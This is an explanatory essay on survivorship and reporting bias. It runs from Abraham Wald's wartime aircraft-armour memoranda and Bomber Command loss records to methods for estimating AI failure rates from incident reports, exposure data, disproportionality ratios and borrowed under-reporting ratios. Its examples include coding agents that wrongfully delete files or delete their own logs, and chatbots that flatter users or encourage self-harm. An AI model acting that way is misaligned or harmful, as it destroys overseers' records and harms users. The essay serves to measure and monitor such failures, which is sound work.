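An overall value of *q* doesn't show which parts of a plane need protection. To identify them, Wald also needed to know how hits would be distributed over the plane if all of them were harmless. The fifth memorandum assumes that each part receives hits in proportion to the area it exposes to enemy fire. If a part's share of the hits on returning planes is smaller than its share of the area, some of the planes hit there must be missing.

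The calculation is short:

**chance of surviving a hit on a part = (its share of hits on returning planes ÷ its share of exposed area) × chance of surviving a hit anywhere**

Wald illustrated this with a new, hypothetical data set. Of 400 planes, 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. The basic equation gives an overall chance of 0.850 of surviving a hit. The returning planes have 202 hits in total.

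| Part | Exposed area (square feet) | Share of area | Hits on returning planes | Share of hits | Chance of surviving a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 35 | 26.9% | 39 | 19.3% | 0.61 |
| Fuselage | 45 | 34.6% | 78 | 38.6% | 0.95 |
| Fuel system | 20 | 15.4% | 31 | 15.4% | 0.85 |
| All other parts | 30 | 23.1% | 54 | 26.7% | 0.98 |

An example with 1,000 hits shows why the formula works. About 269 strike the engines, and if planes survive 61% of those, 164 engine hits are on planes that return. Planes survive 850 of the 1,000 hits overall, so engine hits make up 164 of the 850 hits that analysts can see, or 19.3%.

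The fuselage has twice as many hits as the engines, but a hit on the engines is about eight times as likely to bring the plane down. An officer who armoured the parts with the most holes would protect the fuselage and leave the engines exposed.

The number of holes in a part means little until an analyst compares it with the number expected for its size. Wald's lesson is often summarised as "put the armour where there are no holes", which would also mislead here. The fuel system has the fewest hits, at 31, but it is also the smallest part, and a hit on it is no more dangerous than the average hit.

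Wald proved that the expected number of hits on each part of a plane can't be calculated from the returning planes alone. If a plane has two parts and the survivors were hit only on the first, either the enemy never hits the second part or every hit there is fatal. The survivors would look the same in both cases. Wald suggested either working out the distribution of hits from the spread of the enemy's guns or firing dummy bullets at a plane and counting where they land.

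Wald showed that, if neither is possible, we can still find a minimum chance that a plane survives a hit to a given part by assuming that such hits caused every loss. Suppose that 20 planes are missing and 60 returned with one fuselage hit each. Even if one fuselage hit had brought down each missing plane, planes would have survived 60 of 80 such hits, so the chance of survival is at least 75%. If only 5 planes returned with one engine hit each, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 5 out of 25, or 20%. The engines might be fragile, or the enemy might rarely hit them, so this method can show that a part is fairly safe but not that it is dangerous.

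### The legend and the record

In the more dramatic popular version of this work, officers plan to armour the parts with the most holes until Wald tells them to do the opposite. Nye (2022), in *The mathematician who saved hundreds of flight crews during World War II*, credits Wald with saving lives by changing how the Navy and the Army Air Corps thought about armour.

The memoranda do not recommend armour for any part of any real aircraft. The closest is a remark in the last memorandum that such results could serve as "guides for locating protective armor". Casselman understands that the Statistical Research Group generally answered the questions it received and left military decisions to the military.

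The rest of the story comes mainly from W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group. His 1980 memoir mentions aircraft vulnerability only twice, briefly, and doesn't name Wald either time. *That Survivorship Bias Plane* (Liu, 2025) quotes at length his short follow-up note from the same year, which is more specific. In it, Wallis recalled that the military "was inclined to provide protection" for the parts with the most hits on returning planes. By his account, Wald assumed, on good evidence, that hits fell evenly over the plane, and so realised that returning planes would have fewer hits on the vulnerable parts.

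Wallis's recollection is good support for the core of the story, since he was there. But he wrote it nearly four decades later, and he doesn't say that anyone moved any armour or that losses fell as a result. Casselman at first treated most of the story as "plausible reconstruction", but softened this judgement after the statistician Stephen Stigler pointed him to Wallis's note. Stigler also remembered hearing about the work from Wallis and from his own father, George, who was another member of the group. A letter by Stigler in *Nature* in 1989, which applied the same idea to trilobite fossils, may have started the later retellings.

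The memoranda contain no armour advice, but this is only weak evidence that nobody gave any, because few of the group's papers on the subject are readily available. Around 1980 Wallis brought a box of loose wartime papers to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, who decided that only Wald's were worth keeping. Wallis also wrote a wartime note called *Uses for Aircraft Vulnerability Figures*, which, judging by its title, may have included such advice, but Casselman doesn't know whether it still exists.

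According to DePoy's cover note to Wald's memoranda, analysts later applied the method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego's 1984 article *Abraham Wald's Work on Aircraft Survivability*, which Casselman recommends, gives an easier account of the mathematics. It follows Wald's dummy-bullet argument and works through the same example of 400 planes.

The famous picture of a plane covered in red dots is not based on Wald's data. Liu traced it to the web designer Cameron Moll, who made the original around 2005 by drawing fictitious dots on the outline of a commercial aircraft. A Wikipedia editor added a version with a different plane in 2016. Liu notes that both versions have dots near the inner engines, the area that German training posters from 1943 identified as the most sensitive part of American heavy bombers. If the dots were real data, they would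 suggest that planes often survived hits there.

### Flak and fighters

In his last memorandum, Wald distinguishes between enemy weapons as well as between parts of the plane. In his hypothetical raid, 634 planes attack and 32 are lost. Flak (anti-aircraft fire from the ground) accounts for 294 of the 399 hits on the returning planes. But a flak hit has a 4.5% chance of bringing a plane down, compared with 9.2% for a bullet from a fighter's machine gun and 17.5% for a shell from its cannon, or 53% if the shell hits an engine. Judging by the survivors alone, an analyst would conclude that flak was the main danger, because planes usually survive flak hits and return to be counted.

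Records from the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command show a similar pattern. The night-raid figures below come from *Bomber Command Summary of Sorties and Losses 1939-45*, a page on a website about a Canadian squadron. The page lists four books as its sources, including *The Crucible of War*, the official history of the Royal Canadian Air Force, but doesn't identify which one supplied these figures. The figures are therefore second-hand, and the causes are estimates.

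| Cause | Aircraft damaged, February 1942 to May 1945 | Aircraft lost, July 1942 to May 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Flak | 8,848 | 1,345 |
| Fighters | 1,728 | 2,278 |
| Not enemy action | 3,159 | 112 |
| Unknown | 43 | 2,072 |

Flak damaged five times as many aircraft as fighters did, but among losses with a known cause, fighters caused 1.7 times as many as flak. Fighters destroyed 57% of the aircraft they are known to have hit (damaged plus lost), and flak destroyed 13%. The damage figures start five months earlier than the loss figures, so both percentages are slightly too low.

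The cause is unknown for 36% of the lost aircraft but only 0.3% of the damaged ones. German fighters with upward-firing guns probably caused some of the unexplained losses, since their victims seldom saw them. Even if flak had caused every unexplained loss, it would have destroyed only 28% of the aircraft it hit, about half the figure for fighters. Fighter attacks were therefore more often fatal than flak hits, provided that the estimated causes are roughly right.

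It is less certain which weapon destroyed more aircraft in total. If enemy action caused all the unexplained losses, flak would have to account for nearly three-quarters of them to exceed the fighters' total. That seems unlikely, but the totals alone don't rule it out.

Of the aircraft damaged by fighters, 9.4% were wrecks, compared with 1.7% of those damaged by flak. Someone with data only on damaged aircraft could have guessed from this difference that fighters were more lethal than flak. The guess could have been wrong, because some weapons might either destroy a plane outright or barely damage it.

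These totals can't go into Wald's equation, which needs the number of hits on each plane, but analysts did collect data of that kind. *Statistics of damage to aircraft due to heavy anti-aircraft fire* (1944) covers Lancasters and Halifaxes that returned between July 1943 and February 1944. British and American research sections later worked together on *Vulnerability of bombers to H.A.A. fire* (1944), which compares the numbers of bombers with one, two, three or more holes from anti-aircraft shells. One shell could make several holes, so anyone applying Wald's method to these figures would have to decide whether to count each hole or each shell as a hit.

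### Applying the method to AI

To apply the part-by-part method to AI, we can treat each kind of task as a part of the plane and each failure as a hit. A recorded failure is then a hit on a plane that returned, and the chance of surviving a hit becomes the capture probability. Wald's formula turns into:

**capture probability for a task = (its share of recorded failures ÷ its share of all failures) × overall capture probability**

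An analyst with an incident database knows only the share of recorded failures. Wald could calculate the overall chance of survival because air forces count their planes. Suppose that nobody had counted the departures in the example of 400 planes, and analysts knew only about the 380 that returned. Their data would fit equally well with a *q* of 1, which implies that no planes are missing, a *q* of 0.851, which implies that 20 are missing, or a *q* of 0.5, which implies that 212 are missing.

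Wald knew how many planes were missing because planes that were shot down didn't return. An AI company can count its conversations and agent runs exactly and still have no equivalent number. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody notices, the conversation stays in the logs and looks like a success, as if a plane that had been shot down were recorded as returning with no hits.

The share of all failures is just as hard to find. Wald could use a part's share of the exposed area because gunners had little control over where on a plane their bullets landed. For AI, each task's share of use could serve the same purpose only if every task failed equally often, and differences in failure rates are usually what the analyst wants to discover.

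In the invented example below, people use an AI system 1,000,000 times and file 100 failure reports. Each of the last two columns gives a different explanation of those reports.

| Task | Share of use | Share of reports | Failures per 10,000 uses, if 10% of failures are reported in every task | Percentage of failures reported, if every task fails 10 times per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 30% | 60% | 20 | 20% |
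| Writing help | 40% | 20% | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | 20% | 18% | 9 | 9% |
| Background data processing | 10% | 2% | 2 | 2% |

If reporting is equally good for every task, data processing is the safest, with a tenth of the failure rate of customer service. If every task fails equally often, people miss or ignore 98% of data processing failures. The numbers in the two columns match because we can estimate only the failure rate multiplied by the capture probability from the reports.

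Neither explanation has to be right. If only 0.2% of data-processing failures led to a report, the two reports would represent about 1,000 failures, or 100 per 10,000 uses. Data processing would then be the most failure-prone of the four tasks, unless the reporting rates for the others were also far below 10%. This is the same problem as in the example of Wald's plane with two parts, and more reports would not solve it.

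Outside knowledge could tell the three explanations apart. A careful review of 10,000 randomly chosen data-processing jobs would find about 2, 10 or 100 failures, depending on which explanation is correct. Such a review serves the same purpose as firing dummy bullets at a plane, because it shows where failures occur before any filter has removed them. The results would need regular updating. Wald warned that the angle of attack and the enemy's guns could change from one combat to the next, and a new model or a new group of users could change how an AI system fails just as much.

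Wald's method is a much closer fit for the problem of coding agents that delete their own logs. Suppose a company starts 400 agent runs on separate machines, and each machine should send back a log when its run ends. The company knows how many logs are missing and can count the destructive commands in the logs that arrive. If the numbers matched those in Wald's first example, the basic equation would give a log an 85.1% chance of surviving one destructive command.

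Even here, the company would have to check Wald's assumptions. Some logs could be missing because of network faults, just as some planes could be missing because of engine trouble. Destructive commands also vary far more than bullets do in how much they endanger the log, because the danger depends on which folder they delete. The company could estimate the danger of deleting each folder separately, as Wald's method does for hits to each part of a plane. But agents don't choose folders at random in proportion to their size, so the company would also need to find out which folders they tend to delete.

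## Measuring exposure and reading trends in incident counts

Wald had a total to work from because air forces counted the planes they sent out. To turn a count of AI incidents into a failure rate, an analyst needs a similar total for exposure, and usually has to piece it together from public data. Mengesha and colleagues propose fixing a precise question, estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, and then comparing the periods.

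### Fixing the question

The question "How often do chatbots encourage self-harm?" is too vague to answer because it doesn't specify what to count or what to divide by. Questions in the framework instead take the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

| Part | Meaning | In the study of chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between American users and chatbots |
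| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period of observation | A calendar year |

The denominator should count the occasions when the failure could have occurred. If the study had divided by all conversations, the rate would have risen whenever more people in distress turned to chatbots, even if the replies stayed the same.

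A question can also be too narrow. If an analyst asks only about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, the databases will contain few exact matches but many near misses, such as cases where the person was an adult or survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high proportion of near misses as a reason to widen the question.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

The same failures can give a rising, flat or falling rate, depending on the unit. In this invented example, a coding agent keeps the same number of users for two years, but in the second year each user gives it twice as many tasks and each task involves twice as many actions.

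| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change in deletions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful deletions | 100 | 200 | |
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 | Doubled |
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | None |
| Actions | 10,000,000 | 40,000,000 | Halved |

All three rates are correct. An insurer that charges per customer needs the rate per customer, because each customer now suffers twice as many deletions. A developer who wants to know whether the agent has become more careful would use the rate per task or per action, and would also need to check that the tasks hadn't become harder.

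Analysts outside the companies have to measure AI use with public data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines several public data series into an index of AI use and divides an index of incidents by it. With both indexes set to 1 in 2023, the incident index reached 3.77 in 2025 and the usage index reached 19.26, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out one data series at a time changes the estimated fall to between 69% and 89%.

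Each measure of exposure has a flaw. In a count of users, someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as much as someone who works with one all day. Counts of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, have grown partly because newer models produce long chains of reasoning for slightly better answers. Business spending understates growth in use when prices fall.

The paper interprets the fall as evidence that AI is becoming more reliable per use. But the numerator counts records, some of which, such as account bans, aren't failures. If the chance of recording a failure had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have fallen just as far even if reliability hadn't improved. Since the paper also suggests that under-reporting is growing, its result is weak evidence about failure rates.

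Companies can choose better units because they have the logs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* points out that this came to about 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Someone who sends 200 such messages in a week counts once in a rate per user and 200 times in a rate per message, so a chatbot that deteriorates in long conversations could look much worse by one measure than by the other.

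### Estimating harm and exposure, or abstaining

Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers.

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Mandatory crash filings |
| 2 | A combination of partial sources | User numbers, surveys and company statistics |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | A panel's estimate of harm that nobody has measured |
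| 4 | Nothing adequate, so the analyst abstains | An expert range wider than a factor of 100 |

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. Good exposure data can't rescue a poor estimate of harm.

The researchers abstain from judging the trend in wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors. The AI Incident Database has six matching entries for 2022, covering six arrests, and six for 2024, covering between 15 and 71. But the American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases in each year. State and local police run most of the searches, and nobody keeps a full record of them. Use of the technology is probably spreading, but the evidence doesn't show whether wrongful arrests per search are rising or falling.

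They also abstain on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. In Verizon's data, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the breached organisations were of unknown size, so the apparent fall may only reflect which companies contributed data.

Where the evidence is good enough, the framework combines the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per unit of exposure.

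| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
| **Harm per unit falling** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue the current approach |

These labels describe directions, not amounts. Total harm can grow quickly in a "Mitigating" case if exposure rises faster than the rate falls.

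### The study of chatbots and self-harm

No public source gives the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm, so Mengesha and colleagues built a Tier 2 estimate for the United States.

1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. They filled in the months between by assuming steady growth.
2. They took the 18% of users who are American, then scaled up for other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end.
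3. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% to all of these users. Adding up the months gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They multiplied each month's conversations by an estimated share of bad replies: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers classify the trend as "Mitigating", with medium confidence.

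The simulation assumes that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Across many simulated pairs of years, harm per conversation falls in about 82% and rises in about 14%, with the rest too close to flat to count. The framework treats only the difference between the two, about 68%, as classifiable, and splits it between "Mitigating" and "Escalating" in the same 82 to 14 ratio. The published weights are 58.6% "Mitigating", 9.8% "Escalating" and 31.6% "Unclassifiable". The 58.6% is a deliberately cautious score, lower than the 82% simulated probability that the rate fell.

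Incident databases give very different pictures of the same two years.

| Method of counting | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI Incident Database: entries about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| AI Incident Database: cases that the entries represent | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000-fold to 55,000-fold |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10-fold |
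| OECD monitor: people, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 4 | 4-fold |
| Estimate from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

A language model estimated how many cases each entry covered. Two composite stories account for almost all the growth in the third row. One is about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That number measures exposure rather than bad replies, so it doesn't belong in a minimum count of harm. It also doesn't independently support the main estimate, which relies on OpenAI's figures too.

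The inflated count had little effect here because the framework uses database totals only as a lower bound, and even 110,025 is less than 3% of the estimated 4 million.

### Why the rate fell

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad replies, so dividing harm by exposure gives back that share. If OpenAI's 0.15% should have been 0.3%, harm and exposure would both double and the share would stay the same. The user numbers affect the share only slightly, by giving more weight to the busier months at the end of 2025. The whole fall from 60% to 33% comes from OpenAI's grading of its own models.

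OpenAI selected the test conversations behind those grades because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". Real users probably received bad replies much less than 60% of the time in 2024, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high.

The direction of the trend is more believable than its size. OpenAI reports that its newer safeguards and model cut inadequate replies about self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use. Clinicians it recruited found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, although pairs of experts agreed on only 71% to 77% of the replies they rated. A more cautious calculation replaces the test scores with the clinicians' figure and assumes no improvement before October. This puts the harmful share for 2025 at about 49%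 and the number of harmful conversations at about 5.9 million. The rate still falls, but by about a fifth instead of nearly half.

All of this evidence comes from one company, but the study applies it to every chatbot. By May 2026, Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest service. Character.AI grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users over the two years and is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known deaths. If replies on such services got worse while ChatGPT's improved, the combined estimate would not show it.

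The simulation doesn't address this weakness. It varies harm and exposure independently, even though the researchers calculated one from the other, so its results include uncertainty about user numbers that should mostly cancel out. A better version would vary the number of conversations and the share of bad replies, with a wider range for companies that publish no grades.

Annual totals also hide the decline in harmful conversations in the second half of 2025. Under the study's own assumptions, these conversations rose from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to roughly 150,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 by December. The total for 2025 was still higher than for 2024, so a comparison of the two years shows only an increase. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a period.

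### When a bias cancels

Comparing incident counts from two periods cancels out reporting bias only if the probability that a failure is captured stays constant. The hypothetical system below fails at a constant rate of once per 1,000 uses, and its use doubles from one year to the next.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, steady reporting | Year 2, after publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
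| Failures | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Capture probability | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Records | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Records per million uses | 10 | 10 | 50 |

A data set that consistently captures 1% of failures still gives the correct trend, even though it misses the other 99%. If publicity then raises the share reported to 5%, the failure rate will appear to have risen fivefold when it hasn't changed.

Publicity can have an even larger effect. In 2017 New Zealand's drug-funding agency moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of venlafaxine, an antidepressant. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) tracked the side-effect reports that followed. The national reporting centre received an average of 6 reports a month before any news coverage, about 25 during a period of newspaper stories, and 79 during four months of television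 coverage. Between the two periods of coverage, reports fell close to their original level.

Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect are more likely to notice or experience it. Some of the extra symptoms may therefore have been real, even though the drug was the same throughout. Similarly, a news story about chatbots that flatter their users might lead people to notice flattery they had overlooked, or to provoke it on purpose.

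New legal duties also change the capture probability. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect in January 2027 and will require a few leading developers to report certain serious incidents. If the state receives more reports that month than in December, the law is a more likely explanation than a sudden change in the models. It is safest to start a new series of counts when the rules change.

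Improvements in detection cause the same problem inside companies. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when harmful content gets past the company's blocks, it is usually because a classifier underestimated the severity, and that the company is adjusting the thresholds. A stricter threshold would block more conversations even if users and models behaved as before.

Small changes to a classifier matter most when it counts rare events. Suppose 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag about 450 messages correctly and 1,000 by mistake. If engineers halve the rate of false alarms, the total drops from about 1,450 to 950, and the problem seems to have shrunk by about a third. OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones for this kind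 of reason. Running the old and new classifiers on the same messages for a while would show how much of a change in the count comes from the classifier.

### Comparing reports when exposure is unknown

Drug-safety researchers seldom know how many people take a drug. *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* explains that they developed disproportionality analysis for this situation. They check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, compared with its share of the reports about all other drugs.

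The same calculation works for AI systems. The reports below are invented and concern a coding agent called X.

| | Deleted data | All other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X | *a* = 30 | *b* = 170 |
| All other agents | *c* = 100 | *d* = 1,700 |

The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio:

**reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)**

For agent X, this is (30 × 1,700) ÷ (170 × 100), or 3.0. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) gives the standard formula for the 95% confidence interval:

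**exp(ln(reporting odds ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))**

The interval here runs from 1.9 to 4.6. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule that a combination deserves attention if the lower limit is above 1 and there are at least three reports. Agent X easily meets both conditions.

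The ratio does not depend on exposure. If X had twice as many users, or if its users were twice as willing to complain about everything, *a* and *b* would both double and the ratio would stay at 3.0. The ratio would also stay the same if people reported deletions more readily than other failures, whichever agent was responsible, because *a* and *c* would rise by the same factor. The method fails when people become more willing to report one particular combination, such as deletions by X.

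Even without such a distortion, a ratio of 3.0 doesn't mean that X deletes data three times as often as its rivals. X would have the same ratio if it deleted data exactly as often per task but had only a third as many other failures, which would make it the safer agent.

For this reason, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using the method to estimate risks or rank products. They describe it as a first screening step, after which experts must read the individual reports. Studies that compared disproportionality results with measured risks found only weak to moderate correlations. A low ratio does not prove safety, since it may only mean that people report other problems more.

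### How publicity for one failure hides another

Suppose newspapers reveal that agent X has leaked passwords, and users respond with 400 extra reports of leaks. Deletion reports stay at 30, but *b* rises from 170 to 570. The reporting odds ratio falls from 3.0 to 0.9, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.4, so the warning about deleted data disappears.

Publicity about a competitor can have the same effect. If news coverage of a rival agent's deletions brings in 400 more reports, *c* rises from 100 to 500, and X's ratio falls to 0.6. Drug-safety researchers call this masking.

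COVID-19 vaccines caused masking on a large scale. Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023) found in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection* that reports about these vaccines made up 49% of all reports the World Health Organization's database received in 2021. They searched this database and two national ones for drugs with disproportionately many reports of a given side effect, first with the vaccine reports and then without them.

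| Side effect | Drugs flagged with vaccine reports included | Drugs flagged without them | Share masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 221 | 387 | 43% |
| Myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) | 190 | 280 | 32% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder) | 264 | 288 | 8% |

Removing the dominant reports and repeating the calculation can therefore recover hidden warnings. For agent X, the analyst would remove reports of leaked passwords for all agents. If 20 of X's 170 other reports and 200 of its rivals' 1,700 other reports were about leaked passwords, the table would then contain 30, 150, 100 and 1,500, and the ratio would return to 3.0.

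Masking may matter less in ordinary times. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites evidence that serious masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. But AI incident databases have thousands of entries instead of millions, so a single news story can change the proportions much more.

Publicity can also create a false warning. If a story about deletions by X raised *a* from 30 to 90, the ratio would jump to 9.0 even if the number of deletions stayed the same. In New Zealand, reports of suicidal thoughts rose from about 7 per 100 reports on venlafaxine before the news coverage to about 30 per 100 during the television coverage. An analyst can look for this effect by calculating the ratio each month and checking whether it jumps after a news story.

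### Applications to AI

Nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI incidents or of AI medical devices. Medical devices are the more obvious place to start, since the US Food and Drug Administration already collects reports of their failures in a public database, MAUDE.

The poor quality of these reports is a serious obstacle. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and found much missing information, as well as inaccurate, vague or misleading entries. If a report doesn't make clear what went wrong, nobody can reliably assign it to a column of the table.

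Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, come closest to a disproportionality analysis. For their study of 903 devices, they sorted MAUDE reports into 27 standard types of problem, one of which covers software. To study recalls, they recorded only whether each type of problem had ever occurred with each device. A disproportionality analysis would need the number of reports of each type, which the same classification could supply.

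A related method looks for groups of people instead of types of failure. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) considers systems such as automated loan decisions, where people who believe they were harmed can report it but the database has no information about anyone else. As reports arrive, the method tests whether some group is being harmed abnormally often. This could reveal postcode bias that no single borrower can see, but only if enough borrowers suspect a problem and report it.

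AI incident data can produce a large but misleading reporting odds ratio. In the Agent Incident Registry's main sample, 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents describe attacks or accidents in the field, compared with 7 of the 83 on simple assistants. The reporting odds ratio is 13.8, with an interval from 5.4 to 35, far above any usual threshold. But the ratio depends heavily on what security researchers publish. If they had published another 100 demonstrations against autonomous agents, it would have been 2.8, without any change in how often those agents cause harm.

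## Estimating how many failures were never reported

A reporting odds ratio compares only reported failures, so it can't show how many went unreported. An analyst can estimate that number by applying the ratio of all failures to reported ones from a place with complete records, or by comparing two lists of failures that partly overlap. Both methods rest on assumptions that often don't hold for AI data. Without those assumptions, an analyst can still work out the smallest and largest numbers that fit the evidence.

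### Borrowing a ratio from complete records

The physicist Freeman Dyson joined Bomber Command's operational research section in July 1943. Dyson (2006) recalls in *A Failure of Intelligence* that his superior, Reuben Smeed, wanted him to become the Command's expert on collisions. Bombers were supposed to fly close together in a stream, which made it harder for German fighters to track any one of them. The crews tried to keep out of the stream because they often saw other bombers nearly hit them and almost never saw a fighter. Smeed believed fighters were by far the greater danger, but he had no evidence.

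Dyson couldn't rely on crews' reports to count the fatal collisions over Germany. Crews often reported an explosion followed by two burning objects falling, which they took for a collision. Dyson thought that most of these were single bombers breaking in half, and several crews might report the same explosion. He trusted only the records of collisions over England, where he knew about both the lethal and the non-lethal ones, and the records of bombers that came home from Germany with collision damage.

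His estimate took four steps:

1. Over England, there were about three lethal collisions for every non-lethal one.
2. Heavy bombers had survived seven collisions over Germany.
3. If the English ratio also held over Germany, there had been 21 lethal collisions there.
4. Each lethal collision destroyed two aircraft, so collisions had destroyed 42 aircraft in about 60,000 sorties (flights by one aircraft), or 0.07%.

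With so few cases, each one noticeably changes the estimate. Dyson had found another non-lethal collision, between two light Mosquito bombers over Munich, but one of the pilots confessed that they had been staging a dogfight. Counting that collision would have added six aircraft to the estimate.

Dyson saw two reasons why the ratio might differ over Germany. A badly damaged bomber that could land safely in England might not get home from Germany, so collisions over Germany could have been more lethal. But a crew over England might bail out and let a damaged plane crash, whereas over Germany they would try hard to bring it home. Dyson ignored both effects because they would change the ratio in opposite directions.

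Opposite effects may not cancel out, so the borrowed ratio could still have been wrong. Bomber Command usually lost about 5% of its aircraft on an operation, which would mean about 3,000 aircraft in 60,000 sorties. For collisions to explain even half of those losses, the ratio would have to be about 107 lethal collisions for every non-lethal one, instead of three. Dyson's estimate therefore supported Smeed's view even if the ratio was badly wrong.

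The figure of 0.07% is less certain. Even if the ratio is right, chance variation in a count of seven gives a 95% range of about 17 to 87 aircraft, or 0.03% to 0.14%. Dyson felt confident that he was right within a factor of two, which leaves almost no room for an error in the ratio.

The same reasoning can work for AI. Suppose one company saves a copy of every file before a coding agent touches it, so it can find every wrongful deletion. In a year it finds 40, of which users reported 10. A second company keeps no copies and receives seven reports. If its users report the same share of wrongful deletions, there were 28 in total, and 21 went unreported.

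Here too, the ratio could be wrong in either direction. Users at the first company can restore their files easily, so they may not bother to complain. Users at the second may be less expert and not notice that a file is missing. Unlike Dyson, the second company might need a precise answer, for example to decide how much money to set aside for compensation.

### What drug safety shows about borrowed ratios

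Drug-safety researchers measure under-reporting by looking intensively for adverse reactions in one group of patients, then checking how many of them reached the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 such studies from 12 countries, found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, one report represents about 17 reactions. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, or about 6 to 50 reactions per report.

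Serious reactions were not consistently better reported. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% of reactions went unreported, but in five hospital studies of more serious reactions the median was 95%.

Later work makes a single multiplier look even less useful. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared the number of reactions reported to the US Food and Drug Administration with the number expected from how widely each drug was used. For statins, which lower cholesterol, reports made up between 0.01% and 44% of the expected number, depending on the reaction. For biological drugs, the range was 0.002% to more than 100%. A share above 100% means that the expected number was too low or that some reports described events the drug hadn't caused.

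Reporting rates can vary widely even for the same reaction. According to *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020), the main US system for vaccine reports captured 13% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after ordinary influenza vaccines, but 76% after the 2009 pandemic influenza vaccine. An analyst who used one vaccine's reporting rate to estimate total cases for the other would be wrong by a factor of nearly six.

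The table applies these findings to 20 imaginary reports of an AI failure.

| Source of the borrowed ratio | Share reported | Failures implied by 20 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Median drug study | 6% | 333 |
| Middle half of drug studies | 2% to 18% | 111 to 1,000 |
| Anaphylaxis after seven vaccines | 13% to 76% | 26 to 154 |
| Reactions to statins | 0.01% to 44% | 45 to 200,000 |

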